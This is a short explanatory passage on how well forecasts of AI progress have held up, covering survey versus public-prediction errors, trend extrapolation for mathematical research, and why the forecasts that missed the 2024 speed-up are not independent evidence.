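The direction of the error depends on who made the forecast. Survey medians tended to be accurate or too low, while bold public predictions were often too early.

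Extrapolation also depends on having a trend to extend. Erdil argues that it works better for tasks AI can already do to some extent than for tasks it cannot yet do at all. Mathematical research fits this pattern. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

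Todd's 18 months cover only about four doublings of the time horizon, and much of the surprise had one cause, the faster growth that began in 2024. The many forecasts that missed it are not independent evidence. Raising every long-range forecast because recent ones were too low assumes that growth will exceed expectations again, but the ceiling could still be only a few doublings away.
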